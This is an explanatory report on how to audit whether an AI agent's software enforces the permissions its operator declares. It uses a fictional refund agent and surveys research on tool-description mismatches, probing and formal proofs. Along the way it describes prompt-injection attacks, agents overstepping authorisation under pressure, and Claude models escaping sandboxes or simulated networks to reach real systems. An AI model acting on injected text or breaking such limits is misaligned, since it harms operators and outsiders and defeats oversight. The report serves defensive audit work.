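# Regulatory audit of AI agents: checking stated permissions against enforced and proven ones

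## What is a stated capability envelope, and what would it mean to prove one?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code, file expenses and move money, often without a person approving each step. The organisation that runs an agent, its operator, usually tells other people what the agent may do, such as which records it may read, which payments it may make and whom it may email. This declaration, called a stated capability envelope, lists the actions the agent may take and the limits on their targets, amounts and timing.

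A regulator or an insurer who relies on the declaration needs to know whether the software enforces it. The declaration alone cannot show this, because the operator writes it in a contract or a filing, while the limits themselves, if they exist, are in program code, account settings and access keys. Proving a stated envelope means showing, by a mathematical argument about that software, that it blocks every action outside the list, whatever the model outputs. Choosing the limits is also hard. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ask how an organisation can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict which actions the work will require.

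### How one action reaches the world

A fictional online retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The retailer tells its regulator that the agent may read only the orders of the customer it is chatting with, refund at most £100 per order and £5,000 a day across all customers, and email only the address on file for that customer.

A harness is the software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. A tool is a function the agent can call; the refund agent has one for looking up orders, one for paying refunds and one for sending email. A credential is a secret, such as a key or a token, that an outside service accepts as evidence that the caller may use it. The refund tool holds a credential for the retailer's account at a payment company. An enforcement point is a component outside the model that every action must pass through and that can refuse any action.

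A £40 refund then travels as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the customer's message, together with a list of the tools and the arguments each one takes.
2. The model returns a structured request that names the refund tool, an order number and the amount.
3. The harness reads the request. If it contains an enforcement point, this code compares the request with its rules and either refuses it or lets it pass.
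4. The refund tool calls the payment company and attaches the credential. The payment company checks the credential and moves the money.
5. The harness returns the result to the model, which writes a reply to the customer or makes another request.

*How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on Claude, explains that the model never runs anything on its own. Everything it does to the outside world must first pass through ordinary software, so an auditor can hope to check an agent's permissions without understanding the model. But some of that software belongs to Anthropic, which runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The operator's program is usually notified of these calls only after they finish, so a check in the operator's harness comes too late to stop them.

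The form of the request also affects how easily the harness can check it. A refund request has a field for the amount, and a line of code can compare that field with 100. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that a general tool for running shell commands gives the harness only a string of text, in the same form for every action. The harness would have to work out what the string does before it could allow or block the action.

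Definitions of "harness" vary. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, defines it as the runtime infrastructure between a model's output and an external action. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* also includes the instructions the model operates under. For an audit, it is useful to reserve the word for the software, because instructions and code restrain an agent in very different ways.

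### Permission and ability

"Capability" has two meanings in this field. Liu uses "agentic capability" to mean skill, or how dependably a model and its harness complete long tasks. In an older usage from computer security, a capability is a permission, often in the form of a token that lets its holder do a particular thing. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, follows the security usage, and so does the phrase "capability envelope". The refund agent's envelope therefore concerns orders, refunds and emails, however skilled its model may be at other tasks.

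Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found no correlation across 24 agent configurations between how often an agent finished its task and how often it did something its user had not authorised. The configurations combined four models, two reasoning-effort settings and three harnesses, and each was tested on 286 delegated tasks. One model, GLM 5.3, completed about 95% of its tasks and also had the highest rates of finishing a task while exceeding its authorisation.

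An agent's skill affects which of the available actions it finds and uses. An agent running on a weak model might never attempt a large refund, even though the refund tool accepts one. Replacing that model with a stronger one may suddenly change the agent's behaviour, although the software still permits exactly the same actions.

### Five sets of actions

An audit has to keep five sets of actions apart:

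- S, the stated envelope: the actions the operator tells others the agent may take.
- C, the configured permissions: the actions that the settings, credentials and policy files, as written, allow.
- E, the enforced permissions: the actions that the running system would let through, whatever the agent tried.
- U, the exercised permissions: the actions the agent took in a given period.
- P, the proven envelope: a set of actions that, according to a proof with listed assumptions, E cannot exceed.

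An "action" here has to include its circumstances. A £60 refund is inside S if the retailer has paid out £4,000 so far that day, but outside S if it has paid out £4,970. Similarly, two £60 refunds on one order break the per-order limit, although neither does alone.

Researchers define the stated set in various ways. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a boundary by the data an agent may access, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and how long its permissions last. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "operational envelope" that combines a list of authorised actions with subject areas, safety rules, regulations and a level of autonomy. Their example is a compliance agent that may flag suspicious transactions and file reports but may not approve loans, execute trades or reveal to anyone that they are the subject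 of a suspicious-activity report. Leaving out the loan tool enforces the ban on approving loans, but the disclosure rule depends on the meaning of what the agent writes, so no simple comparison of fields can check it.

Suppose the refund agent's harness takes the customer's number from the login session and the email address from the customer's record, so the model cannot choose either. The payment credential has no limit on amounts. A settings file contains a daily refund limit of £5,000, but the harness only uses it to warn a manager, then pays anyway. The £100 rule exists only in the model's written instructions.

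| | Stated (S) | Configured (C) | Enforced (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading orders | Current customer's only | Current customer's only | Current customer's only |
| Refund on one order | Up to £100 | No limit per order | Any sum the payment company will process |
| Refunds in a day | Up to £5,000 | Up to £5,000 | Any total |
| Email | Address on file | Address on file | Address on file |

Someone who compared the retailer's statement with its settings would notice that the £100 limit is missing but would pass the daily limit. Only examining the running system or its code would show that the daily limit stops nothing. Real products also have mismatches between settings and behaviour. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and the agent created an email draft without asking them.

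### Why written instructions are not enforcement

The retailer's model receives the £100 rule at the start of every conversation and nearly always obeys it, but that doesn't narrow E, which covers whatever the agent might try. In their survey of 21 proposed permission systems, Michael and Roesner classify reliance on an agent's best-effort compliance as "None", meaning no known enforcement mechanism. Tuan and Sanyal likewise call guardrails in the prompt probabilistic and warn that a model can ignore them in adversarial or unusual conditions.

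One reason is prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads during its work redirects it. Anthropic's example is an email in a user's inbox that tells the agent to disregard its instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and can mistake one for the other. A dishonest customer could type into the refund agent's chat that head office has approved a full £900 refund for a television. If the model acts on this message, nothing else prevents the refund, because the agent already holds a credential that covers the payment. *AGENTCAP* (2026) makes the same point about injection in general, that the attacker has no check to defeat.

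Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, an intermediary that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The customer has no right to £900, but the payment company sees only the retailer's credential, which covers that amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), therefore distinguishes holding a valid token from having authority for a specific request. It argues that software should decide anew at each tool call whether the request is authorized.

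Agents can exceed their written limits without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents written tasks and deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, they did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). Every task contained some source of pressure, and most were synthetic variants of 44 documented cases, so the figures do not predict how often a real refund agent would overpay. They do show that a written limit can fail when everybody involved means well, as might happen when a customer tells a refund agent a sad story about a broken £140 kettle.

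Some operators have a second AI model review each action. This adds a component that can refuse, but E is still hard to determine because it includes every refund the reviewer might ever approve, and nobody can list those. A check written in ordinary code, by contrast, gives the same answer to the same request each time. *AGENTCAP* also puts the limits into the credential. An approved request receives a short-lived signed token for one action, resource and session, and a separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call.

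Even in code, a £100 rule that only refuses single payments above £100 would allow nine payments of £100 on the same television. The enforcement point therefore has to keep a record of earlier payments. Surapani and colleagues count limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in the field.

### What a proof would establish

The relation an auditor wants is E ⊆ S, "every enforced action lies within the stated envelope". Nobody can check it by listing E, which takes in every request a model could make in every order. A proof gets round this by way of the larger set P. The argument has two steps:

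E ⊆ P (the proof) and P ⊆ S (a comparison of two descriptions), therefore E ⊆ S.

Metere's method is one way to obtain a P. An analysis examines a program without running it and computes a set of effects. If the analysis is sound, this set includes every effect the program can produce, though it may also include some that never occur. Metere treats the model as an adversary that may send any request, so the argument doesn't assume that the model behaves well, but it does assume that the harness intercepts every request.

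Suppose the retailer now adds code that caps the running total on each order at £100, and the analysis follows the amount from the model's request to the payment. It finds a range from £0 to £100, so P fits inside S for this limit. If the amount instead passes through a currency-conversion library that the analysis cannot read, the analysis has to record "any amount", and P then contains the £900 refund even though the running system would refuse it. P alone is not enough to tell whether the limit is broken or the analysis is too coarse. Someone has to refine the analysis until P fits, or find a concrete sequence of requests that gets £900 paid. For the refund agent as the retailer first built it, such a sequence is easy to find, and a finer analysis would not make P fit because E itself extends outside S.

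The retailer could also make its statement true by widening it. The agent's behaviour must stay within the declaration, but Metere explicitly allows the declaration to be broader than the behaviour. A retailer that declared "the agent may refund any amount" would therefore pass on that limit. A proof can establish that a statement is true, but the regulator or insurer must still judge whether an agent with those permissions is acceptable.

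Strictness on one limit can't make up for laxity on another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) defines one envelope as lying within another only if it is no more permissive in any dimension. If an agent has a £50 refund cap but can email anyone, its envelope and the retailer's stated one are incomparable, meaning neither contains the other, and the audit fails on email. Shajari also describes a timing problem in which a system approves and queues an order, the limits tighten, and a worker program then executes the order under the old approval. If the retailer lowered its cap to £50, an £80 refund already in the queue would break the new stated limit unless something checked it again at payment.

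Proofs of this kind are still rare. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed in the spring and early summer of 2026, 11 had policies written in a formal notation, and none had a proof that the enforcement code was correct. Michael and Roesner still think such proofs are worthwhile, partly because the enforcement code is a small part of any agent.

### Why a clean record is not enough

An operator without a proof may offer its logs instead. Suppose the refund agent has paid 3,000 refunds, all within the limits. Then U ⊆ S, and U ⊆ E because the system allowed every action the agent took. We can't infer from either fact which untried actions the system would also allow. It would have allowed the £900 refund throughout, but perhaps no customer asked for it, or the model declined each time.

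From a record of 3,000 refunds with no breach, an auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in a thousand breaks the limits, provided that the cases are independent and future ones resemble past ones. Future cases will not resemble past ones once a customer has worked out a successful injection, and they will not be independent if that customer uses it many times in an afternoon, as may happen. A new version of the model also undermines the assumption that future cases will resemble past ones.

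Logs are much stronger evidence against a stated limit than for it. If they contain a single £140 refund on one order, E extends outside S and the stated limit is false.

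## How often do stated and actual permissions differ?

There seems to be no published count of how often deployed agents can do more than their operators say. Such a count would compare the enforced permissions, E, with the stated envelope, S. Researchers have instead compared tool descriptions with tool code, permissions with what a task requires, and model behaviour with the limits of a test. A regulator would be misreading any of these results by quoting it as the failure rate of stated envelopes.

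### Tool descriptions and the code behind them

Many agents get their tools from tool servers, which are programs that offer ready-made functions. Agents often connect to these servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A server gives the model each tool's name, input fields and a description in ordinary language. The model chooses tools from this information without seeing their code, and nothing in the protocol checks that the information matches the code.

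In the Fudan University study *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They found that the description and code disagreed in 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. Another 2,170 tools had no description, so the share among tools they could check is 11.2%.

This compares part of the stated envelope (S) with part of the enforced envelope (E). A tool's author writes its description for the model, whereas an operator writes a stated envelope for a regulator or a customer. The tool's code determines only what the tool would do if called, and a harness might still block the call. But an operator who copies tool descriptions into a stated envelope will copy their errors too.

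The study's definition separates what a tool is for, its functions (Φ), from what it does to its surroundings, its effects (Ψ), such as writing files or sending data. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

A tool's functions have to match its description exactly, so a tool fails if it does more or less than described. Its effects only have to stay within the description, which is the same relation as E ⊆ S. Shi and colleagues divide the failures into seven types and illustrate them with variations on a tool that searches local files by name. The last column of the table applies the auditor's test to their examples.

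| Type | Example | Does the tool exceed its description? |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | The description adds cloud files, but the code searches only local ones | No |
| Undeclared function | The code also searches cloud storage | Yes |
| Misclaimed function | The code deletes the file | Yes |
| Ambiguous function | The description mentions only "processing" files | Too vague to tell |
| Undeclared effect: heavy resource use | The code first indexes the whole disk | Yes |
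| Undeclared effect: changed state | The code opens the folder to every user of the machine | Yes |
| Undeclared effect: data leak | The code uploads the search to a remote server | Yes |

The researchers' program, DCIChecker, finds each tool in the source code and collects the function that runs when the model calls it, along with its helper functions down to three levels. It then picks out sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the description with the code twice, once when asked whether they are consistent and once when asked whether they are inconsistent. If its answers conflict, a third prompt has it decide between them. On real tools, the model found only 47% of the inconsistencies with the first prompt alone, while with the second it found all of them but raised a false alarm about one time in five.

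Shi and colleagues checked the program's accuracy by reviewing 400 results by hand, 200 that it had flagged as inconsistent and 200 that it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the passed tools were inconsistent. Precision (the share of flags that were correct) was therefore 96.0%, and recall (the share of real inconsistencies found) was 97.5%.

The recall figure is too high because flagged tools make up half of the hand-checked sample but only a ninth of the tools with descriptions. If the sample's rate of five misses per 200 passed tools holds for all 15,123 tools that the program passed, it missed about 380 inconsistent ones. Its recall would then be nearer 83%, and the true share of inconsistent tools would be about 13%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five misses, but the published share of inconsistent tools is probably somewhat low.

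Overclaiming was the most common type, at 35.4% of cases. It inconveniences anyone who needs the missing function, but a regulator can mostly ignore it because a tool that does less than its description stays inside S. Undeclared effects, which do take an agent outside its description, made up 24.8% of cases, or about 473 tools (2.5% of the 19,200).

The 2.5% excludes undeclared and misclaimed functions, which also exceed the description. The totals also count each tool only under its main fault, although a tool can have several. One PDF converter's description says it works locally, but its code uploads the document to an outside service, so it both overclaims and leaks data. Excluding only the tools whose main fault is overclaiming leaves 6.4% of the total, and some of those have descriptions too vague to breach.

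Overclaiming does matter to a regulator when the missing function is a safeguard. One tool submits orders to a trading exchange. Its description says the user must approve each order first, but its code submits orders immediately. Another tool's description says it runs database queries safely, but its code runs any query it receives and saves the changes. A safeguard in the description makes S smaller, so when the trading tool's code omits the approval step, every unapproved order it submits falls outside S.

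Over-declaring permissions can also be a fault. *Agent skills* are bundles of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) treats a capability that a skill declares but never implements as the more direct breach of least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions it needs. A system may grant a permission because a skill has declared it, whereas an overstated description gives a tool no extra access.

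Although 775 servers (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool, 183 servers accounted for 60% of all cases. An inspector who finds one inconsistent tool therefore has good reason to read the rest of that server's code. General security scanners are a poor substitute for reading the code; Semgrep, for example, flagged only five of the 197 tools that the manual check confirmed as inconsistent.

The study covers only servers written in Python, which make up nearly 40% of working MCP servers. The researchers read the code without running it, and a server's owner can change the code afterward.

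### Whether a person has to approve

Operators often say that a person approves what their agent does. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect models to tool servers and found that only 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool call until a person approves it. Logs of at least some tool activity (90.8%) and switches for turning servers or tools on and off (77.2%) were far more common. The study used a language model to classify each application's controls and left out projects with fewer than ten stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

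In the other 62.8% of applications, the model can call any enabled tool without anyone's consent. In NextChat, for example, the model's request goes straight to the tool, and the application only logs it.

These figures describe one feature of E but don't compare it with S, because the researchers did not collect what the developers say about approval. A missing approval step is a discrepancy only if someone has claimed that the step exists. The survey suggests that a business should check for the step if it builds on open-source software of this kind and tells its insurer that a person approves every payment. Even where the step exists, it may cover only some tools, or a user may be able to switch it off.

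### Permissions wider than the task

An agent can also hold permissions that its work does not require. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could spot these from the configuration before the agent runs. It used 1,187 configurations from six sources and scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. Flagging every permission as excessive scored 0.601, because it misses no excess permissions. A combination of five simple rules scored 0.654. It found 91% of the excess permissions, but its score implies that about half of its alarms were false. A language model acting as judge scored 0.695.

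Reading configurations with simple rules is only slightly better than suspecting every permission, and part of that small gain may come from how the researchers built the collection. In one of the six sources, the permission that the task needs always comes first in the list, so a rule that looks only at position finds all 510 excess permissions there without error. Zhao, who led the work, recommends in a later paper, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), that anyone who claims an agent can catch excess permissions should compare the agent with a trivial method on each data source separately.

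The benchmark compares C, the configured permissions, with what the agent needs, which is not one of the five sets. A permission wider than the job requires still passes an audit of containment if the operator has declared it, and an agent may need a permission that its operator forgot to declare. Need is also hard to establish. For one source, Zhao and colleagues labelled a permission excessive if the agent did not use it in a recorded run, and they acknowledge that this does not prove the agent could do without it. For example, a refund agent may go months without needing to look up a cancelled order. In another source, the researchers added the excess permissions themselves, so the collection cannot show how common they are.

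In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt and colleagues analysed 940 Android apps and found that about a third requested permissions they did not need. Android enforced its list, so an app could not use a permission it had not requested. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) contrasts such earlier platforms with agent skills, where the field for listing permissions restricts nothing and a skill can reach far more than it lists. Counting listed permissions therefore gives some information about E for an Android app, but not for a skill.

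### What running systems let through

Rashidi's (2026) review of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports that security tests have found that many of the permission checkers already in use fail. Such tests compare C with E, as does Michael and Roesner's walkthrough of five commercial agents, which are too few to give a rate.

A developer's check of a single product comes closer to comparing S with E. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) tested a self-built harness against 30 rules that such software ought to meet. Eleven held, 14 did not and five went untested. Of the nine rules that concern permissions, three held, four failed and two went untested. The failures include a rule that refusals take priority over approvals and another that stored logins stay hidden from every tool. If we treat the rules as a stated envelope, the harness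 broke it in several places, and its builder learned of some of the breaches only by testing. These results cover one product, and nobody other than its builder scored it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) documents a gap between stated and enforced permissions that did damage. In four tests of hacking skill, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

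That search compares U, the exercised permissions, with S, so it could find only gaps that a model had used, and it could miss some of those if the logs were incomplete. Anthropic had also been wrong about which tests were connected to the internet. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others from tests that turned out to have internet access, including the transcript with the fourth incident.

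### How often a model uses a gap

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives its models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help complete the task. The weakening makes the enforced permissions (E) broader than the stated ones (S), and the test measures how often the model uses the extra access.

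*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

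Figures for Siren vary widely depending on what they count. A Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. The newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of unauthorised use was 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. The rate of unauthorised use is more relevant to studying a model's intentions, but the rate of reaching outside is more relevant to a permissions audit, because a successful reach past the boundary is already outside S, whatever the model does next.

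Neither a newer model nor better instructions would narrow E, though either may reduce the number of attempts to reach outside the sandbox that appear in the logs. In tests, telling models what the sandbox forbids and to stop and report when they lack access cut the rate of such attempts by 68% to 96%. 杨 also relays Anthropic's caution that these measures cannot replace fixing the sandbox, and that the test results do not measure how often models reach outside it in real use.

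A gap can also open without any fault in the software. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so C and E agreed. The exercise was meant to stay within a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 left that network and affected real people and organisations. Comparing the settings with the running system would not have revealed the problem, because the settings themselves allowed more than the exercise's intended scope.

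### What nobody has counted

To find out how often E exceeds S in regulated businesses, researchers would need a sample of deployed agents, a precise statement from each operator, and access to the running systems. Public code is not enough. The fictional retailer's code might show how its refund tool works, but not that its payment credential has no limit, because that information is in a private account at the payment company.

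The size of the gaps is unknown too. A refund agent that can pay £101 when its stated limit is £100 counts as one failure, and so does an agent that can empty the account. We also don't know how many agents each faulty tool affects. Shi and colleagues counted each tool once, however many businesses use it, so their 9.93% is not the chance that a given agent has a misdescribed tool.

A first survey of real deployments would probably have to rely on volunteers. Operators who suspect that their limits don't work have little reason to take part, so the survey would probably underestimate how often stated and actual permissions differ.

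## How can a limit on an agent's permissions be tested or proved?

An auditor with access to one agent can check its limits without a survey of all agents. The methods differ mainly in how many requests they cover. A test covers only the requests somebody tries, while a proof can cover every possible request, as long as the real system matches the proof's description of it. The refund agent is a good trial case because its software enforces neither the £100 limit per order nor the £5,000 daily limit.

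### Probing the running system

The simplest method is to attempt a forbidden action and see whether it fails. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, studied how well coding agents work when a company restricts their network access, file access and administrative rights. Before each run, their software sent a set of probes to the restricted system:

- Direct probes attempted each forbidden operation and confirmed that it failed.
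- Adversarial probes tried to get round the restrictions, for example by starting one command shell inside another or contacting a server by its numerical address.
- Enablement probes confirmed that permitted operations still worked.

If a required probe failed, the agent never started, and the software replaced the sandbox with a new one.

For the refund agent, a direct probe would call the refund tool with a £101 refund on a test order. The agent as first built would pay it, which would be enough to show that the stated limit is false. Once the retailer has added a cap, adversarial probes might send two £60 refunds for one order, send them at the same instant, or give the amount in yen. An enablement probe would check that a £40 refund still goes through, since a tool that rejects every request would pass all the other probes.

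The probes have to call the tool directly. If an auditor types a request for £900 into the chat and the model declines, that shows how the model responded but not whether E, the enforced permissions, would have blocked the call.

A single round of probes also goes out of date, and operators have a reason to loosen limits later. Under the strictest policy that Davidovich and colleagues tried, task completion rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all 12 agents, and their costs per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

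Passing a probe is weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose an auditor draws n requests independently and at random, and the system handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the source of the earlier bound of one in a thousand for 3,000 clean refunds, and it gives about 1% for 300 clean trials.

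The bound holds only for requests drawn in the same way as the test requests. Suppose the retailer's new cap works for pounds but ignores yen, and one ordinary request in 100,000 is in yen. Then 3,000 random probes have only about a 3% chance of including one. A dishonest customer who discovers the fault can ask for yen every time, and the cap will fail every time, however many random trials it has passed. Repeating one probe thousands of times doesn't help either, because ordinary code returns the same result for the same request.

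Agents also look for untested routes when no attacker is involved. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs under the strictest policy to find out why costs had risen. In 97% of cases, the reason was that the agent had given up on a blocked route and built another, for instance by compiling its tools from source code. The policy allowed those routes, but an agent that searches this persistently may also find one that the operator meant to close.

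### Comparing two written policies

If the stated limits and the settings are both written in a precise notation, a computer can compare them for every possible request. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, does this for the policies that determine who may use its customers' data and machines. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) describes the AWS tool Zelkova, which translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver takes a formula about such things as numbers, text and dates, and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

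To find out whether policy A allows anything that policy B forbids, the solver looks for a request r that satisfies

allowed by A(r) and not allowed by B(r).

If a check finds a request that policy A allows and policy B does not, that request is a concrete example of the gap. If it proves that no such request exists, B allows every request that A allows.

For the refund agent, let a be the amount of the requested refund and p the amount already refunded on the same order. The stated policy, B, allows a refund only if p + a ≤ 100. The table compares B with three versions of the retailer's settings.

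| Policy A: what the settings allow | What the solver looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any refund | a > 0 and p + a > 100 | a = 101, p = 0 |
| Any single payment up to £100 | 0 < a ≤ 100 and p + a > 100 | a = 100, p = 100 |
| Refunds up to £100 in total per order | p + a ≤ 100 and p + a > 100 | No such request |

The first result shows that the limit is missing. The second shows the loophole that allows nine payments of £100 on one television. A tester who tried only large single payments would miss it. In the last row, the two conditions contradict each other, so the solver can rule out every amount without trying any of them.

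Swapping A and B shows whether the settings are stricter than the statement. In the preface to a Manning security book, an engineer who joined AWS recalls that Zelkova could already tell whether two policies were effectively the same, whether one was more permissive, or whether they were not comparable. An auditor can accept settings that match the stated permissions or are stricter, and should reject any others.

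Real policies are harder to compare than this one because they contain text patterns, exceptions and rules that override one another. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, states that the problem Zelkova solves is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A solver may therefore run out of time on a difficult policy, and an auditor should treat a timeout as "unknown".

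Businesses outside Amazon have built similar tools. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how the software company Stedi uses Z3, a publicly available solver from Microsoft, to check that its own accounts and identities can never reach customers' data. This rule is a small example of a stated envelope. The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* describes how its speakers rebuilt a simplified Zelkova from the published paper, but argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this kind of policy. That may be true of a policy as short as the retailer's, which a careful reader could check by eye. The case for a solver is stronger when an agent's permissions come from dozens of overlapping policies.

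Cedar, an AWS language for writing access policies, was designed for this kind of analysis. AWS contrasts this analysis with the usual practice of testing sample questions, like whether Alice can view a particular document, which catches only the obvious mistakes. The retailer could write its refund rule in a language like Cedar, but its harness would have to supply the correct value of p with each request, or the comparison would be worthless.

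A policy comparison checks only C, the configured permissions, so the retailer's daily limit would pass even though the harness does not enforce it. Cedar slightly narrows the gap between configured and enforced permissions. Metere points out that its evaluator, the program that applies the rules to a request, has been formally verified. However, an operator's harness must still call the evaluator before every action and enforce its decision.

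### Bounding what the tools' code can do

An agent can stay within its policy and still do something forbidden if a permitted tool has undeclared effects. Metere's method for agent skills addresses this with three layers of checks that compare a skill with its manifest, the list of capabilities it declares.

The analysis of the skill's scripts summarises a file path as a pattern, a web address as a set of possible hosts, and a number as a range. For each command in the script, a rule turns the summaries of its inputs into a summary of its effects. For instance, a command that opens a file for writing adds "may write to any path matching this pattern". The analysis repeats each loop until the summaries stop changing, widening them if necessary so that it finishes. If it cannot summarise some code, such as a command that runs text as a program, it records that the script may do anything.

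| Layer | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the scripts | No script can cause an undeclared effect, whatever its input | Requests that the model sends to tools directly |
| Typed dispatch | No undeclared kind of request gets from the model to a tool | What a script does after a permitted request has started it |
| Bounded search | No session up to a set length changes the outside world without a matching approved entry in the log | Longer sessions, which a check during operation must catch |

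In typed dispatch, the harness sends all requests through one function, which accepts only requests whose capability is on the manifest. A compiler checks this before the program runs. In the bounded search, the model may send any sequence of requests, and a solver looks for one that would leave a change unlogged.

Metere's worked example is a skill that fetches a web page and summarises it. The script analysis found that the skill also wrote files to a cache folder, which was not listed in its manifest. The operator could declare the write or change the script. After the operator declared it, the other two layers passed, and the solver found no violation in any session of up to 100 requests.

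Metere's dispatch rule checks the kind of action, not the amount, so a manifest that lists payments would let the refund agent issue a £900 refund. The retailer would have to add the amount to the condition, which this kind of type system permits. Similarly, the script analysis would have to compute a range for each order's running total as well as for single payments.

The software Metere released is weaker than the method. It searches scripts for text patterns instead of analysing them fully, so it can miss a command that appears under another name. It also replaces the solver with a program that checks sequences of requests one by one. With three declared capabilities, plus one symbol for anything undeclared, there are 4¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 requests, or about 10⁶⁰, so the program can only cover much shorter sessions. Metere suggests about eight requests for a skill with ten capabilities,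 which already gives over 200 million sequences. A certificate from the released tools therefore justifies less confidence than the theorems do, and an auditor should ask which analyser and session length produced it.

All three layers also assume that the harness itself works correctly.

### Proving the enforcement software

Few designers of permission systems have tried to remove that assumption. None of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed came with a proof of its enforcement code. Two, *f*-secure and FORGE, had formal analyses of their designs but not of the programs that implement them. Among the 11 systems with formal policies, some used security labels that track where data may flow, others used typed languages, and one used temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events. Twelve systems enforced their policies deterministically, which makes their behaviour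 repeatable, but repeatable behaviour can still be wrong, as with the retailer's deterministic harness, which pays every refund above the daily limit.

The review covers only systems in which users can set permissions for themselves. Outside that group, *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework that passes a model's chosen actions to tools, enforces its policy whatever the model does. Moon and Varshney gave PocketFlow an interface of four kinds of action and a policy with three rules: the agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a set number of steps.

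Moon and Varshney represent the model as a procedure with no contents that can return any action the interface allows. The proof must hold for every such action, so it doesn't depend on the model's training, skill or intentions. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof connects a simple description of the framework, which plainly obeys the policy, to a detailed one, which follows the actual program. The checker confirms that every step of the detailed version corresponds to a step of the simple one, so the detailed version must obey the policy too. Dafny then translates the verified program into Python, the language the agent runs in.

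A proof for the refund agent could have the same form. Its policy would allow a payment of amount a on an order only if

(paid on this order) + a ≤ 100 and (paid today) + a ≤ 5,000.

Suppose all totals are within their limits at the start of the day's first session. The harness either refuses a request, which leaves the totals unchanged, or pays it after checking that the new totals would be within the limits. Each request therefore keeps the totals within their limits, and by induction no sequence of requests can break either limit. A person can follow this argument quickly, and the checker confirms that the code makes the comparison on every path to a payment, including paths that run after an error.

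The result depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, the condition that every outside effect passes through the verified code. If the agent can also run arbitrary shell commands, the proof shows little more than that it may run them. The guarantee also depends on a trusted base of software that must work correctly, including the Dafny checker, its compiler and the small piece of code that turns the model's text into an action. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a memory fault in this kind of trusted software, beneath a verified compression program.

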